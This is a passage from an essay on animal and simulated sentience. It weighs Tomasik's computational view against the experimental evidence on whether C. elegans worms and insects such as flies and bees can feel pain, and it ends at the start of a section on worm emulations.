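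In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, Tomasik allows even strained interpretations, such as reading Searle's wall as a word processor, a spreadsheet or a frustrated preference, but he gives the last reading little weight because it is implausible. He also notes that someone could describe two electrons that repel each other as preferring to be further apart. Particles vastly outnumber programs, so anyone who finds this description convincing should probably worry far more about physics than about software. The particles in the ecologist's computer could then matter more than all the sheep in the model.

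### How this differs from panpsychism

Panpsychists think mind or experience is a basic feature of the physical world, so even an electron may have a little. Tomasik calls eliminativism and panpsychism "two sides of the same coin" because neither draws a sharp boundary around conscious things, and he sometimes describes his own view as a kind of panpsychism about computation. But most panpsychists think it is an objective fact that an electron has experience. Tomasik thinks neither electrons nor people have such an extra property, and that how much to care about simple systems is partly a choice. In the case of simulations, a panpsychist could say that the particles in a chip have the same simple experiences whichever program is running, while Tomasik looks at what the program does.

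Magnus Vinding, a philosopher and friend of Tomasik's, objects in *Consciousness Realism* that someone in agony is in agony however an observer interprets them. Many people will find this natural objection decisive. Tomasik answers that people who think sentience is a matter of fact should still admit some chance that simple programs have it. Simple programs would then count a little for them because they might be sentient, as they do for him because they are sentient to a small degree.

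People who agree with Tomasik about consciousness don't have to agree with him about the sheep. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) discusses the ethics of illusionism, a related theory that denies that experience has the special felt properties philosophers traditionally attribute to it. An illusionist could identify pain with an elaborate set of reactions found only in complex animals, and deny that following two or three rules amounts to a faint version of it.

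### What exactly zero would require

Someone who thinks sentience is a matter of fact can give the sheep exactly zero weight only if they are certain it feels nothing. Accepting Seth's arguments about living bodies isn't enough, since Seth himself doesn't claim that certainty. Global workspace theory implies that the sheep feels nothing, because it has no modules and broadcasts nothing, but anyone relying on the theory would have to be certain it is true.

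Tomasik's own theory makes a weight of exactly zero easier to defend. If the weight is partly a choice, a person can choose zero for every agent below a certain complexity without making a factual mistake. They would have to accept either a somewhat arbitrary cutoff or a weight that shrinks gradually and reaches zero before agents as simple as the sheep. Others could grant the sheep a tiny chance of sentience but refuse to let tiny chances or weights guide their decisions, however many sheep there are.

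Admitting a chance above zero commits a person to very little, because the same reasoning applies to thermostats and perhaps to rocks. It also doesn't settle whether the ecologist should switch off the model. If switching it off is as likely to spare the sheep some amount of harm as to deprive them of an equal amount of good, its expected value is zero, even though the sheep might be sentient.

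## Are nematodes sentient?

Copying the neurons of *C. elegans* can reproduce its feelings only if it has any. If the worm is sentient, then 302 neurons, the number in the hermaphrodites usually studied in laboratories, are enough for sentience. If it isn't, the smallest sentient emulation would have to be of some other animal.

Nematodes can learn, which biologists once assumed was impossible for such a small, fixed nervous system. They also weigh hunger against danger and flee for minutes after a brief electric shock. Any of these behaviors could be a sign of feeling or a reflex that involves no feeling, so an experiment helps tell the two apart only if a reflex would have given a different result.

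### Harm and hunger

*C. elegans* has sensory neurons that respond to harsh touch, heat and harmful chemicals, and it moves away from all three. This is nociception, which a simple reflex would be enough to produce. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023), a review of the evidence for minimal consciousness in the worm, adds that the worm has an opioid system closely related to the mammalian one. In one experiment, morphine changed how long nematodes took to react to heat, by an amount that depended on the dose.

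The morphine result rules out a completely rigid reflex, but not a reflex that chemicals can adjust. Morphine also weakens withdrawal reflexes in rats whose spinal cord no longer connects to the brain. The worm's own opioids are known mainly for regulating how much it eats, so their presence isn't strong evidence of pain.

Worms also seem to weigh harm against reward. They will cross a barrier of copper, which they normally avoid, to reach an attractive smell, depending on how concentrated the copper is and how hungry they are. Many scientists treat such trade-offs as evidence of feelings, on the theory that animals compare different options by how pleasant or unpleasant they feel.

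In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) tested this idea by tracing the neurons responsible for the trade-off between feeding and avoiding octanol, a strong-smelling alcohol that worms dislike. A feeding worm that meets dilute octanol stops quickly, backs up a little and then carries on feeding. A hungry worm keeps going for longer before it stops, but then backs up a long way and searches for food in another direction.

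Five types of neuron are enough to explain why feeding worms respond to dilute octanol faster than hungry worms. ASH detects octanol, and worms without it ignore the dilute chemical. Food makes cells in the worm's throat release serotonin, which makes ASH more responsive. AWC is more active when there is no food. AIB combines the signals from ASH and AWC and passes the result to RIM and AVA, and AVA drives the backward crawl. Hungry worms without AIB stop as quickly as feeding worms. Worms without food also respond like feeding worms if an experimenter gives them serotonin.

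A reflex with adjustable sensitivity would produce the same behaviour. Suppose a worm stops when g × C reaches 10, where C is the concentration of octanol and g is the sensitivity of the neurons that detect it. If food raises g from 2 to 5, a feeding worm stops at a concentration of 2 and a hungry one stops at 5. The worm appears to balance danger against hunger, but this mechanism doesn't require it to feel either.

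Zalucki and colleagues compare the worm's circuit with one in the mammalian spinal cord that responds when a muscle stretches. In both, sensory neurons connect to layers of intermediate neurons, which control movement. Since the spinal cord alone isn't conscious, they conclude that trade-offs are not a criterion for experience in worms.

This is a good reason to discount the octanol trade-off as evidence of sentience, but it gives little reason to conclude that the worm isn't sentient, because the five types of neuron are only part of its nervous system. The claim about the spinal cord is also less secure than it looks. Zalucki and colleagues support it with a paralysed patient who felt the position of his body when doctors stimulated his cortex, the brain's outer layer. This shows that he didn't need his spinal cord to have the feeling, but it doesn't rule out that a spinal cord has feelings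 of its own.

Explaining a behaviour completely in terms of neurons doesn't rule out a feeling. If neuroscientists one day explain a person's flinch that fully, the person will still be in pain. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, a 2026 paper that is sceptical of private felt qualities, argues that explanations of worm behaviour don't need them, but warns against inferring that the worm has no experience.

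In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch (2025) address the objection that the worm's mechanism is too simple for conscious experience. They would keep trade-offs as a marker but ask for more demanding ones, in which an animal weighs future risks and opportunities using information from many sources. The octanol circuit doesn't obviously meet that standard.

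### Learning

Worms that fall ill after eating a harmful bacterium learn to avoid it, even if they were attracted to it before. Worms normally approach salt, but after 15 minutes or more in salty surroundings without food, they strongly avoid it for a few minutes.

Reflexes can change with experience, so we would expect some learning even in worms without feelings. If a cue and a harmful event occur together, a connection between the neurons that detect them could grow stronger. This mechanism should fail when there is a gap between the two, because the cue's signal has faded by the time the harm arrives. Learning across such a gap is called trace conditioning, and a 2014 study found that worms couldn't do it.

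That result fits the reflex account and means worms don't meet Ginsburg and Jablonka's standard of unlimited associative learning. But that isn't evidence that worms lack experience, since a conscious animal need not show every marker. The worms may also have failed because of how they were tested. Becerra and colleagues suggest repeating the test with things that matter to worms in nature, such as harmful bacteria.

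Worms show a more sophisticated learning effect called blocking. If one cue already predicts an outcome, they learn little about a second cue that appears alongside it. But simple programs that learn from prediction errors also show blocking, because when a program already expects an outcome, there is no error to learn from.

These experiments also provide little evidence about pain in particular. According to the review *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, most experiments that train worms to avoid something pair it with starvation, which is different from teaching them that a cue predicts pain.

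### Running from an electric shock

Tee, Young and colleagues report the most striking behaviour in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* (2023). They placed worms on a small patch of food between two copper plates 6 cm apart and applied an alternating voltage. At 30 volts, the worms sped up from about 0.1 to 0.2–0.3 mm per second and left the food. After a five-second shock, they kept moving fast for about a minute and a half.

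At 75 volts, most worms slowed during the shock and sped up once it ended. A 45-second shock at this voltage kept them moving fast for more than two minutes. When a 30-volt current stayed on for ten minutes, the worms slowed after about five and a half. They weren't simply tired, because worms given five separate 30-second shocks kept speeding up for much longer.

Tee and colleagues compare this behaviour with four features that the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs consider typical of emotions:

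- **Persistence:** the state outlasts its cause.
- **Scalability:** a stronger cause produces a stronger response.
- **Valence:** the state is positive or negative.
- **Generalisation:** a state with one cause affects responses to other things.

They think the worms show the first three and possibly the fourth, and suggest the response may reflect "a form of emotion, akin to fear".

The simplest kind of reflex would end soon after the shock, so the persistence of the response counts against it. But a reflex that triggers a slow chemical change would also last, just as a lamp with a motion sensor can stay on after the movement stops. Tee and colleagues found a sign of such a process in worms with a mutation that stops them from making finished neuropeptides, a class of small signalling molecules. These worms stayed fast for much longer after a shock, so neuropeptides normally help to end the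 response.

The evidence for scalability is mixed, since 75 volts for a minute did not increase the worms' speed. The evidence for valence is that worms ignored food while fleeing, though food usually affects them strongly. But a worm could ignore food because the shock had disrupted its senses or locked it into fast crawling. Tee and colleagues didn't test whether worms learn to avoid a smell or place that they associate with the shock. Such learning would be better evidence that the shock is unpleasant.

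Other laboratories have seen different reactions to electricity. In *Modulating Behavior in C. elegans Using Electroshock and Antiepileptic Drugs* (Risley, Kelly and colleagues, 2016), shocked worms became paralysed and twitched, then recovered and moved normally. The fleeing response may therefore depend on the voltage and the set-up. The laboratory that discovered this response has published a step-by-step method, *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues, 2026), which should make the response easier for others to check.

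### Worms under anaesthetic

Anaesthetics remove consciousness in people, so some researchers look for a similar change in worms. For *Collapse of Global Neuronal States in Caenorhabditis elegans under Isoflurane Anesthesia* (2020), Awal, Wirak and colleagues recorded about 120 neurons at once in the head of each of ten worms, first without anaesthetic and then at two concentrations of isoflurane, a gas used in human surgery.

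| Isoflurane | Average correlation between neurons | Share of activity that three shared patterns explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.196 | 89% |
| 4% | 0.026 | 58% |
| 8% | 0.053 | 76% |

In awake worms, large groups of neurons were active together, in patterns that matched behaviours such as crawling. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the neurons remained active but their activity was no longer coordinated. *CaNetiCs*, a 2025 reanalysis of the same recordings, supports these findings.

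The collapse shows that an awake worm has a coordinated state that anaesthetic can disrupt, but not that the state involves experience. We would expect the same collapse in a worm without feelings, because any network will lose its coordination if a drug weakens the signals between its parts. In *Anesthesia as Decoupling?*, an editorial on the experiment, Hudson (2020) points out that anaesthetics also slow the movements of plants and stop amoebae, which are single cells with no neurons, from responding to their surroundings.

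Later work makes the simple explanation more likely. Chang, Mazuera and colleagues (2026), in *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane causes global suppression of neuronal activity*, identified individual neurons in 15 worms and found that isoflurane suppressed each one roughly in proportion to its activity when the worm was awake. The busiest and best-connected neurons, which keep the others coordinated, therefore lost the most activity, so the drug could disrupt coordination without acting on a special mechanism for consciousness.

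The similarity to people is also incomplete. Becerra and colleagues note that worms don't respond to propofol, the anaesthetic with the best evidence that it causes unconsciousness in people.

### Checklists for consciousness

Becerra and colleagues compared the worm with six hallmarks of consciousness, most of which come from work on unlimited associative learning.

| Hallmark | Does the worm have it? | Main evidence |
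|---|---|---|
| Distinct states of the whole nervous system | Yes | Sleep-like periods, and coordinated activity during crawling |
| Combining information | Yes | Responses that depend on touch, temperature and chemicals together |
| Flexible values | Perhaps | The switch from approaching salt to avoiding it |
| A body and a self | Perhaps | Neurons that take the worm's own movements into account when sensing temperature |
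| Mental states that are about things | Not known | Only limited signs that it maps its surroundings |
| Selective attention | Not known | None |

Some researchers think the worm may have a basic kind of experience that isn't about anything in particular. That possibility is hard to support or rule out. Even the two tests they think the worm passes are easy to pass. As part of their evidence on whether it combines information, they cite a model that reduced 277 of the worm's neurons to six connected units and found that an approximate measure of integrated information was above zero. Many simple networks would also score above zero.

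In 2021, Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence on crabs, lobsters and octopuses for the British government, using eight criteria for pain, such as nociceptors (neurons that detect harm), responses to painkillers, trade-offs and associative learning. Britain then extended its animal sentience law to these animals. Zalucki and colleagues calculate that *C. elegans* meets five of the eight criteria, and Birch's team considered some crustaceans highly likely to be sentient because they met at least three.

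The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine assumes that a worm with 302 neurons isn't conscious and concludes that nociceptors, trade-offs and associative learning can't be valid markers of consciousness. Her conclusion depends on that assumption. Birch and colleagues instead question whether the worm meets the trade-off criterion, because one reflex may just be suppressing another.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch includes nematodes among four "investigation priorities", animals that current evidence doesn't justify treating as serious candidates for sentience, though further research could. This classification seems reasonable, since the worm shows several behaviours associated with sentience, but nearly all of them have a plausible explanation without feelings.

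### Barron and Klein against Andrews

Andrew Barron, a neuroscientist who studies insects, and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that nematodes lack subjective experience, although they think insects have it. They think experience requires a single internal model that combines the state and movement of an animal's body with its surroundings. A worm responds to what it is sensing now and to its internal condition. When hungry, it moves around more, at random, and doesn't head for the place where it last found food. Barron and Klein conclude that worms lack the spatial memory that such a model needs.

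Zalucki and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in reply. Worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze, using touch and a sense of their own movement, and still went the right way after the experimenters removed the smell of food. This shows that worms can use memory as well as their current sensations, but not that they have an internal map, because a worm could succeed just by learning to turn left.

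Becerra and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Fruit fly larvae search for food much as worms do, crawling forward and turning at intervals. If searching this way means that worms aren't conscious, the same reasoning seems to apply to the larvae, even if adult flies are conscious. Barron and Klein could accept that, or point to other abilities that larvae have. Either way, their argument depends on the claim that experience requires a model of the animal in its surroundings. If a bare feeling of discomfort could exist without such a model, the worm's poor navigation would be irrelevant to whether it is sentient.

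In 2024, the philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed that scientists start by assuming that all animals are conscious. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, she thinks the usual method only confirms consciousness in animals that people already considered worth investigating. She applies the British review's markers to *C. elegans* and finds high confidence that it has four of them, which is enough for "substantial evidence" of sentience under the review's rules. She also discusses sponges, which have no neurons but whose larvae avoid light and seek suitable places to settle.

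The starting assumption matters a lot when the evidence is weak. Suppose the worm's behaviour is five times as likely if worms are sentient as if they aren't. Someone who began with a 2% probability that worms are sentient would end up at about 9%, while someone who began at 50% would end up at about 83%. Andrews is right that strong initial doubt about worms is also an assumption, and that scientists don't often defend it.

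But her proposal can't supply the missing evidence about worms, because it assumes the answer, and it concerns consciousness, not valence. If it is correct for sponges, which have no neurons, then experience would not depend on neurons. That would remove the reason for treating 302 neurons as an important number, and a simulation that copied only the worm's neurons might leave out whatever produces experience.

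### Experiments that could change minds

A better maze could test Barron and Klein's claim. Experimenters could train worms to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, then release them from the arm opposite their original starting point, with no smell or other cue to guide them. Worms that had learned only to turn left would go to the wrong arm. Worms that headed for the correct place would probably have some kind of map, and Barron and Klein would have to reconsider their claim.

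For pain, the most useful test would be to pair a neutral smell with Tee and colleagues' shock and measure whether worms later avoid the smell. In a stronger test, researchers would offer worms food with and without morphine and check whether shocked worms choose the morphine more often than unshocked ones, and stop choosing it when they recover. A reflex that morphine merely weakens wouldn't by itself make a worm seek out the drug. If careful versions of these experiments repeatedly failed to find such learning or drug-seeking, the case for a fear-like state would become much weaker. It would also weaken if researchers found that worms' long run after a shock depended only on how quickly a few neurons cleared one chemical.

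Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, suggests looking for a group of abilities that conscious perception makes easier, then testing whether they appear and disappear together. In people, researchers can use masking, in which a second stimulus stops them from consciously noticing the first, though the brain still processes it. It might be possible to mask smells in worms in a similar way. If masking removed trace conditioning and other difficult kinds of learning but left simple learning intact, the pattern would resemble the difference between conscious and unconscious perception in people. Nobody can run this test until worms pass the difficult learning tasks without masking.

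Worm experiments are unlikely to change the minds of people who think experience requires a cortex. Key, for example, has argued on those grounds that fish don't feel pain. Evidence that people can have experiences without a working cortex would challenge this view much more than any result in worms. No single result in worms would refute Andrews's proposal, since she offers it as a starting point for research. It should be judged by whether it leads to a theory that predicts something new about animals whose consciousness is not in doubt.

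## Are insects sentient?

Barron and Klein think that insects have experience but nematodes do not. If they are right, the smallest emulation that could copy an animal's feelings would probably be of an insect. A bee has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024). Fruit flies have fewer neurons than bees, and programmers are now simulating them neuron by neuron.

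### The midbrain argument

Barron and Klein start from the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory of human consciousness. As Birch explains, Merker locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. He gives a large role to a part called the superior colliculus, which combines information from the senses and turns the animal towards objects. Barron and Klein reason as follows in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016):

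1. The vertebrate midbrain builds a single model of the animal's moving body in its surroundings and uses it to control behaviour.
2. Having such a model is enough for subjective experience, even without a cortex.
3. Parts of the insect brain do the same job, notably the central complex, a small region in the middle.
4. Insects therefore have subjective experience.

They think vertebrates and insects evolved these models to solve the same problems. A moving animal has to distinguish changes it causes, such as the scene sliding past as it turns, from changes in the world. It also has to find its way to places it can't currently sense.

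In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman showed part of this model operating in living flies. They held a fly's head still under a microscope and let it walk on a ball floating on air, inside a curved screen. When the fly turned the ball, the picture on the screen turned too. They divided a ring of neurons in the central complex into 16 wedges and used the microscope to measure the activity in each.

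When the fly saw one bright stripe on the screen, a single "bump" of activity appeared on the ring and moved round it as the fly turned. To test whether the bump was simply a picture of the stripe, researchers showed the fly a scene with several features. There was still only one bump, about 85° wide compared with 82° for the stripe. In complete darkness the bump kept following the fly's turns, but errors built up. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes held its place for more than 30 seconds. The ring therefore works as a compass that combines sight with the fly's own movements.

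This is good evidence that flies have part of the model Barron and Klein describe, although Seelig and Jayaraman didn't know where or how the brain adds forward movement. Seelig and Jayaraman suspect the ring is an attractor network, in which neighbouring neurons typically excite one another and suppress those further away, so that only one bump of activity survives. The ring is weak evidence that flies feel anything, since a programmer could build one like that from 16 simulated units. Barron and Klein's argument depends much more on the claim that such a model is enough for experience.

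The insect physiologist Shelley Adamo is one of the critics whom Klein and Barron answered in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse* (2016). She accepts that a bee must model its body and surroundings to forage, but she is surprised that anyone would call this ability consciousness. Merker's theory is meant to explain why it is, and Key and his colleagues criticise that theory in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021). They say that most neuroscientists consider the cortex necessary for human experience. Merker relied on the behaviour of rats without a cortex and of people with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. Key and his colleagues think that experiments in which researchers removed the superior colliculus refute the theory. Even Mallatt, a biologist who mostly supports Barron and Klein, considers some of Merker's ideas controversial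 and suggests changing them.

Barron and Klein compare brains by what their parts do, so by their argument a program that did the same things would also seem to be sentient. This is awkward because a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a house and tracks its own position in it comes close to qualifying. Barron and Klein could require a richer model or a living brain, but the experiments on flies don't show whether either is necessary.

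### Counting evidence for pain

Another method is to list the signs of pain that scientists look for in any animal and see how many of them insects show. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, did this with the eight criteria that Birch's team had used for crabs and octopuses. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, set them out in full:

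1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has neurons that detect harm.
2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception.** Pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Analgesia.** The animal's own chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harm in the way we would expect if they relieved pain.
5. **Trade-offs.** It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest a common scale.
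6. **Self-protection.** It tends or guards the injured part of its body.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns about harm in ways that go beyond linking two events that overlap in time.
8. **Analgesia preference.** When injured, it seeks out a painkiller or a place that provides one.

Gibbons and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies of six insect orders. The table combines their counts from *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* with one later change.

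| Adult insects | Criteria met | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong evidence |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong evidence |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4, or 5 after an experiment in 2024 | Substantial evidence, then strong |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 | Substantial evidence |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 | Substantial evidence |
| Beetles | 2 | Below substantial |

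The review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but many combinations of insect and criterion have not been studied. Beetles may score low only because few people have looked for signs of pain in them.

The totals can also mislead. Octopuses meet seven criteria, and by Zalucki and colleagues' count *C. elegans* meets five, more than bees met in 2022. Responding to this kind of worry in the discussion below *Short research summary*, an online account of the review, co-author Meghan Barrett said that some criteria matter more than others. According to Irvine, the worm fails the second criterion because it has no integrative brain region, and biologists are unlikely to have missed one, since they have mapped its whole connectome. All adult insects meet that criterion.

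Barrett's answer is reasonable, but giving the criteria different weights requires a view about what produces pain, and the list was meant to avoid needing one. *Phenomenal interface theory*, a paper on the most basic forms of consciousness, similarly accepts counting markers as a way to judge whether insects are conscious, but not as an explanation of how or why they would be.

### Hot feeders and burnt antennae

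Gibbons, Versace and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on trade-offs in insects, reported in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022). They offered bumblebees four feeders. Two always contained 40% sugar solution, and the other two contained 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group of bees. Each pair had its own colour. Each bee first foraged with all the feeders at room temperature, then with the 40% pair heated to 55 °C.

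When all four feeders contained 40% sugar, bees took about half their meals from one pair before it was heated and only 30% while it was hot. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees fed from the hot ones. The statistical support for this trade-off is modest, because a result at least this strong would have occurred by chance about 4% of the time if heat had made no difference to how bees responded to the sugar on offer.

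Bees also learned to choose feeders by colour or position. On average, they landed on a feeder without drinking 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last. A bee that picks a feeder from a distance isn't yet touching the heat or the sugar, so it must be using memory, whereas a worm could cross octanol simply because its neurons are less sensitive when it is hungry.

A learned score would be enough to explain the bees' choices, though. Suppose a bee's brain stores +4 for 40% sugar, +1 for 10% sugar and −2 for heat. A hot feeder with 40% sugar then scores 2, which is more than a cool feeder with 10% sugar (1) but less than a cool one with 40% sugar (4). The experiment rules out an adjustable reflex, but not learning without feeling, because simple learning programs store numbers like these. Gibbons and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with pain.

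Sceptics used to say that insects don't tend their wounds, at a time when nobody had measured this properly. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) touched one antenna of some bees with a soldering iron at 65 °C, touched others with an unheated iron and left a third group alone, then filmed the bees for 25 minutes.

| First two minutes | Grooming of touched antenna | Grooming of other antenna |
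|---|---|---|
| Hot iron | 6.7 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Unheated iron | 1.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna for about 18 seconds and the other for about 2, whether or not the iron had been hot. The evidence that they were tending a wound comes entirely from the first two minutes. Gibbons and colleagues argue that the brain must be involved, because signals from the antenna go straight to it. But a brain can control a response without any feeling, as the human brainstem does when people blink without noticing.

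### Shadows and lost legs

In 2015 William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues passed a shadow repeatedly over fruit flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster, hopped and occasionally froze, and more shadows produced a stronger response. Flies that were feeding left the food, and they stayed away longer if they had seen more shadows. Anderson also helped devise the four features of emotion that Tee and colleagues later looked for in worms.

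As in the shocked worms, some state in the fly must outlast the stimulus. Gibson and colleagues modelled this state as a quantity S that rises with every shadow and leaks away in between. The voltage of a point neuron behaves the same way. Suppose each shadow adds 1 to S, S halves every 10 seconds, and a fly returns to its food when S falls to 1. The fly stays away for 10 seconds after two quick shadows and for about 33 seconds after ten. An agent-based fly with one extra variable would do the same, so the lasting state does not require neurons, and it apparently does not require feelings either.

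Researchers have since made the test more precise. *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease* describes a version in which 13 flies walk in separate tunnels under a screen. Forty shadows, each lasting two seconds, pass at irregular intervals over 40 minutes, so the flies can't learn when to expect one.

A fly's response also depends on what it is already doing. According to *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, flies that are walking slowly when an object looms over them are more likely to freeze than to flee. Flies normally prefer light, but they may start to avoid it if an experimenter clips their wings. This could be useful, since a fly that can't take off is easier to catch in the light. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed flies to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies can still jump, but hunger doesn't change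 how likely they are to do so, so the brain must be adjusting the reflex.

The evidence that looks most like human suffering concerns injury. *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* (Khuong, Wang et al., 2019) found that flies become chronically hypersensitive after nerve damage. The injury kills neurons that normally hold back the escape response, so the fly tries to escape from things it previously tolerated. Disrupting GABA, the chemical those neurons use to signal, produced the same state without any injury.

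*Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) uses a version of the same method. Healthy flies jump repeatedly on a surface at 42 °C but rarely at 38 °C. Flies that lose a middle leg become hypersensitive at 38 °C, though not within the first day. This hypersensitivity depends on astrocytes, the non-neuronal cells that Cao mentions in her argument about function below the neuron.

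People with nerve damage can feel pain from a light touch, partly because of a loss of inhibition. This makes flies useful for studying chronic pain. But the drop from 42 to 38 °C in the temperature that triggers escape would also happen in a fly without feelings if the same neurons died. It would be stronger evidence of feeling if injured flies would give something up to be rid of the condition.

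Chittka, a co-author of the bee studies, goes further in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025), which reviews work on insect emotions, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other. For example, fruit flies without opportunities to mate seek out alcohol, although drinking it shortens their lives. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* also gives this example. Chittka and colleagues accept that it is still uncertain whether insects are conscious, and that researchers don't even agree about what produces consciousness in people.

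### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point to experiments that found no sign of pain. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening, Venini and Srinivasan, 2017) describes experiments in which some honeybees had a clip put on one leg and others had the end of a leg amputated. The bees could then drink plain sugar solution or sugar solution with morphine. Bees with a clip drank no more morphine than healthy bees. Bees that had lost part of a leg drank more of both solutions but didn't prefer the one with morphine.

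Crump and colleagues reply that insects have no opioid receptors, so morphine may do nothing for them. They add that both feeders were available at the same time, so even a bee that felt better later might not have known which one had helped. These are good replies, and they make the experiment very weak evidence.

In 1984 the entomologist Craig Eisemann and colleagues reported that an insect with an injured foot kept pressing it down as hard as before. Crump and colleagues reply that the insect may have suppressed its pain, as soldiers sometimes do in battle. That is possible, but if tending a wound counts as evidence for pain, ignoring one should count at least a little against it.

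Insects can also do complicated things without a brain. A cockroach's leg, connected only to a cluster of neurons in the thorax, can show something like learned helplessness after electric shocks. In learned helplessness, an animal that couldn't escape earlier shocks becomes worse at avoiding later ones. It is a standard model of depression in rats. In fruit flies it seems limited to the situation where the shocks happened, whereas mammals lose motivation much more widely.

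Other results could have simpler explanations. Bumblebees that unexpectedly receive a drop of sugar are more willing to investigate an ambiguous signal, which some researchers have called optimism. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar may simply have increased their appetite for more. Faunalytics' *Insects, Pain, And Robotics* summarises a sceptical review that finds the behavioural evidence equivocal and insect nervous systems simple compared with those of mammals. But the reviewers say that nobody knows the minimum brain size for experience, so they can't reach a definite conclusion.

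Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* argues that the burden of proof lies with the sceptics. Pain evolved at some point, harm strongly motivates insects, and pain is the simplest explanation for that motivation unless pain requires a feature that insects lack. But the same argument would apply to nematodes, which are also motivated by harm, and sensitivity to harm would explain their behaviour as simply as pain would. The case for sentience is stronger in insects than in worms because of particular abilities, especially choosing from memory, rather than because insects avoid harm.

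### The New York Declaration

Andrews, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo launched *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* in 2024. It claims "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds. It also calls consciousness "at least a realistic possibility" for every other vertebrate and for a wide range of invertebrates, among them insects, octopuses and crabs. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect these animals.

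This is a much weaker claim than the headline "Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness", and a person could sign it while thinking that insects are probably not conscious. One commenter on the insect review recalled that Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave fruit flies a 25% chance of being conscious, an estimate consistent with signing.

An opinion piece in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, nevertheless calls the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. It notes that more than 280 researchers signed the declaration at first and 480 later. The philosopher Ben-Yami objects that the declaration's idea of consciousness is confused. He thinks its only coherent claim is that animals have sensations, which he says everybody already knew.

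Signing the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness doesn't imply a view about simulated insects. Harnad, Seth, Koch and Chalmers all signed it, and they disagree sharply about whether software could feel anything.

### Markers to look for in a simulated fly

Each of these markers comes from experiments on living flies, and a programmer could look for it in a simulated fly that nobody had built or trained to show it.

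| What living flies do | How to test a simulated fly |
|---|---|
| One bump of brain activity tracks the direction they face, even in the dark | Switch off vision, turn the fly, then stop it and see whether the bump holds for 30 seconds |
| Hunger makes them less likely to jump from heat, but only if the brain is attached | Apply the same heat to a hungry fly and a fed one, then disconnect the brain and repeat |
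| Repeated shadows drive them from food, and more shadows keep them away longer | Pass two shadows, then ten, and time the return |
| Their response to a threat depends on their state, and clipped wings can make them avoid light | Show the same looming object at two walking speeds, then disable the wings and offer light and dark |
| They learn to avoid a smell that came before a shock, even after a short gap | Leave several seconds between smell and shock, then offer the smell alone |
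| After losing a leg, they become hypersensitive to 38 °C | Remove a leg and test the fly over several simulated days |
| A drug that calms vertebrates, γ-oryzanol, makes them avoid light less | Add the drug's effects on neurons and see whether the behaviour follows |

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing experiment would test whether injured insects seek relief. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid, and they came to prefer the chamber where a local anaesthetic had taken effect. Uninjured octopuses didn't. Researchers could repeat this with flies missing a leg, using a drug already shown to reverse the hypersensitivity at 38 °C. If only the injured flies came to prefer the chamber with the drug, a weaker reflex wouldn't explain the preference. If the drug worked and the injured flies still showed no preference, that would be evidence against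 pain, unlike the honeybees' indifference to morphine.

Barron and Klein's theory also predicts that if the central complex supports a fly's experience, switching off its compass neurons would disrupt the more demanding markers of sentience, such as learning across a gap in time, all together while leaving simple escape reflexes intact. If those markers survived, they would be poor evidence for the kind of experience Barron and Klein describe. Insects are also better subjects than worms for Birch's proposed masking test, because they can do the difficult learning tasks.

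Experiments on flies or worms can't settle the disagreement with Key. If human experience turned out to always need a cortex, Barron and Klein could no longer rely on the theory that links a fly's compass to feeling, but the markers in flies and bees would still need explaining.

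## What simulated worms reproduce and what they leave out

If worms can feel, a simulated worm could feel too only if it copied the right parts of a real one. Zanichelli and colleagues consider *C. elegans* the animal with the most mature tools and data for emulation. After decades of work, the best simulated worms crawl, and a few steer towards food or salt, but none comes close to a real worm's range of behaviour.

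### Early models

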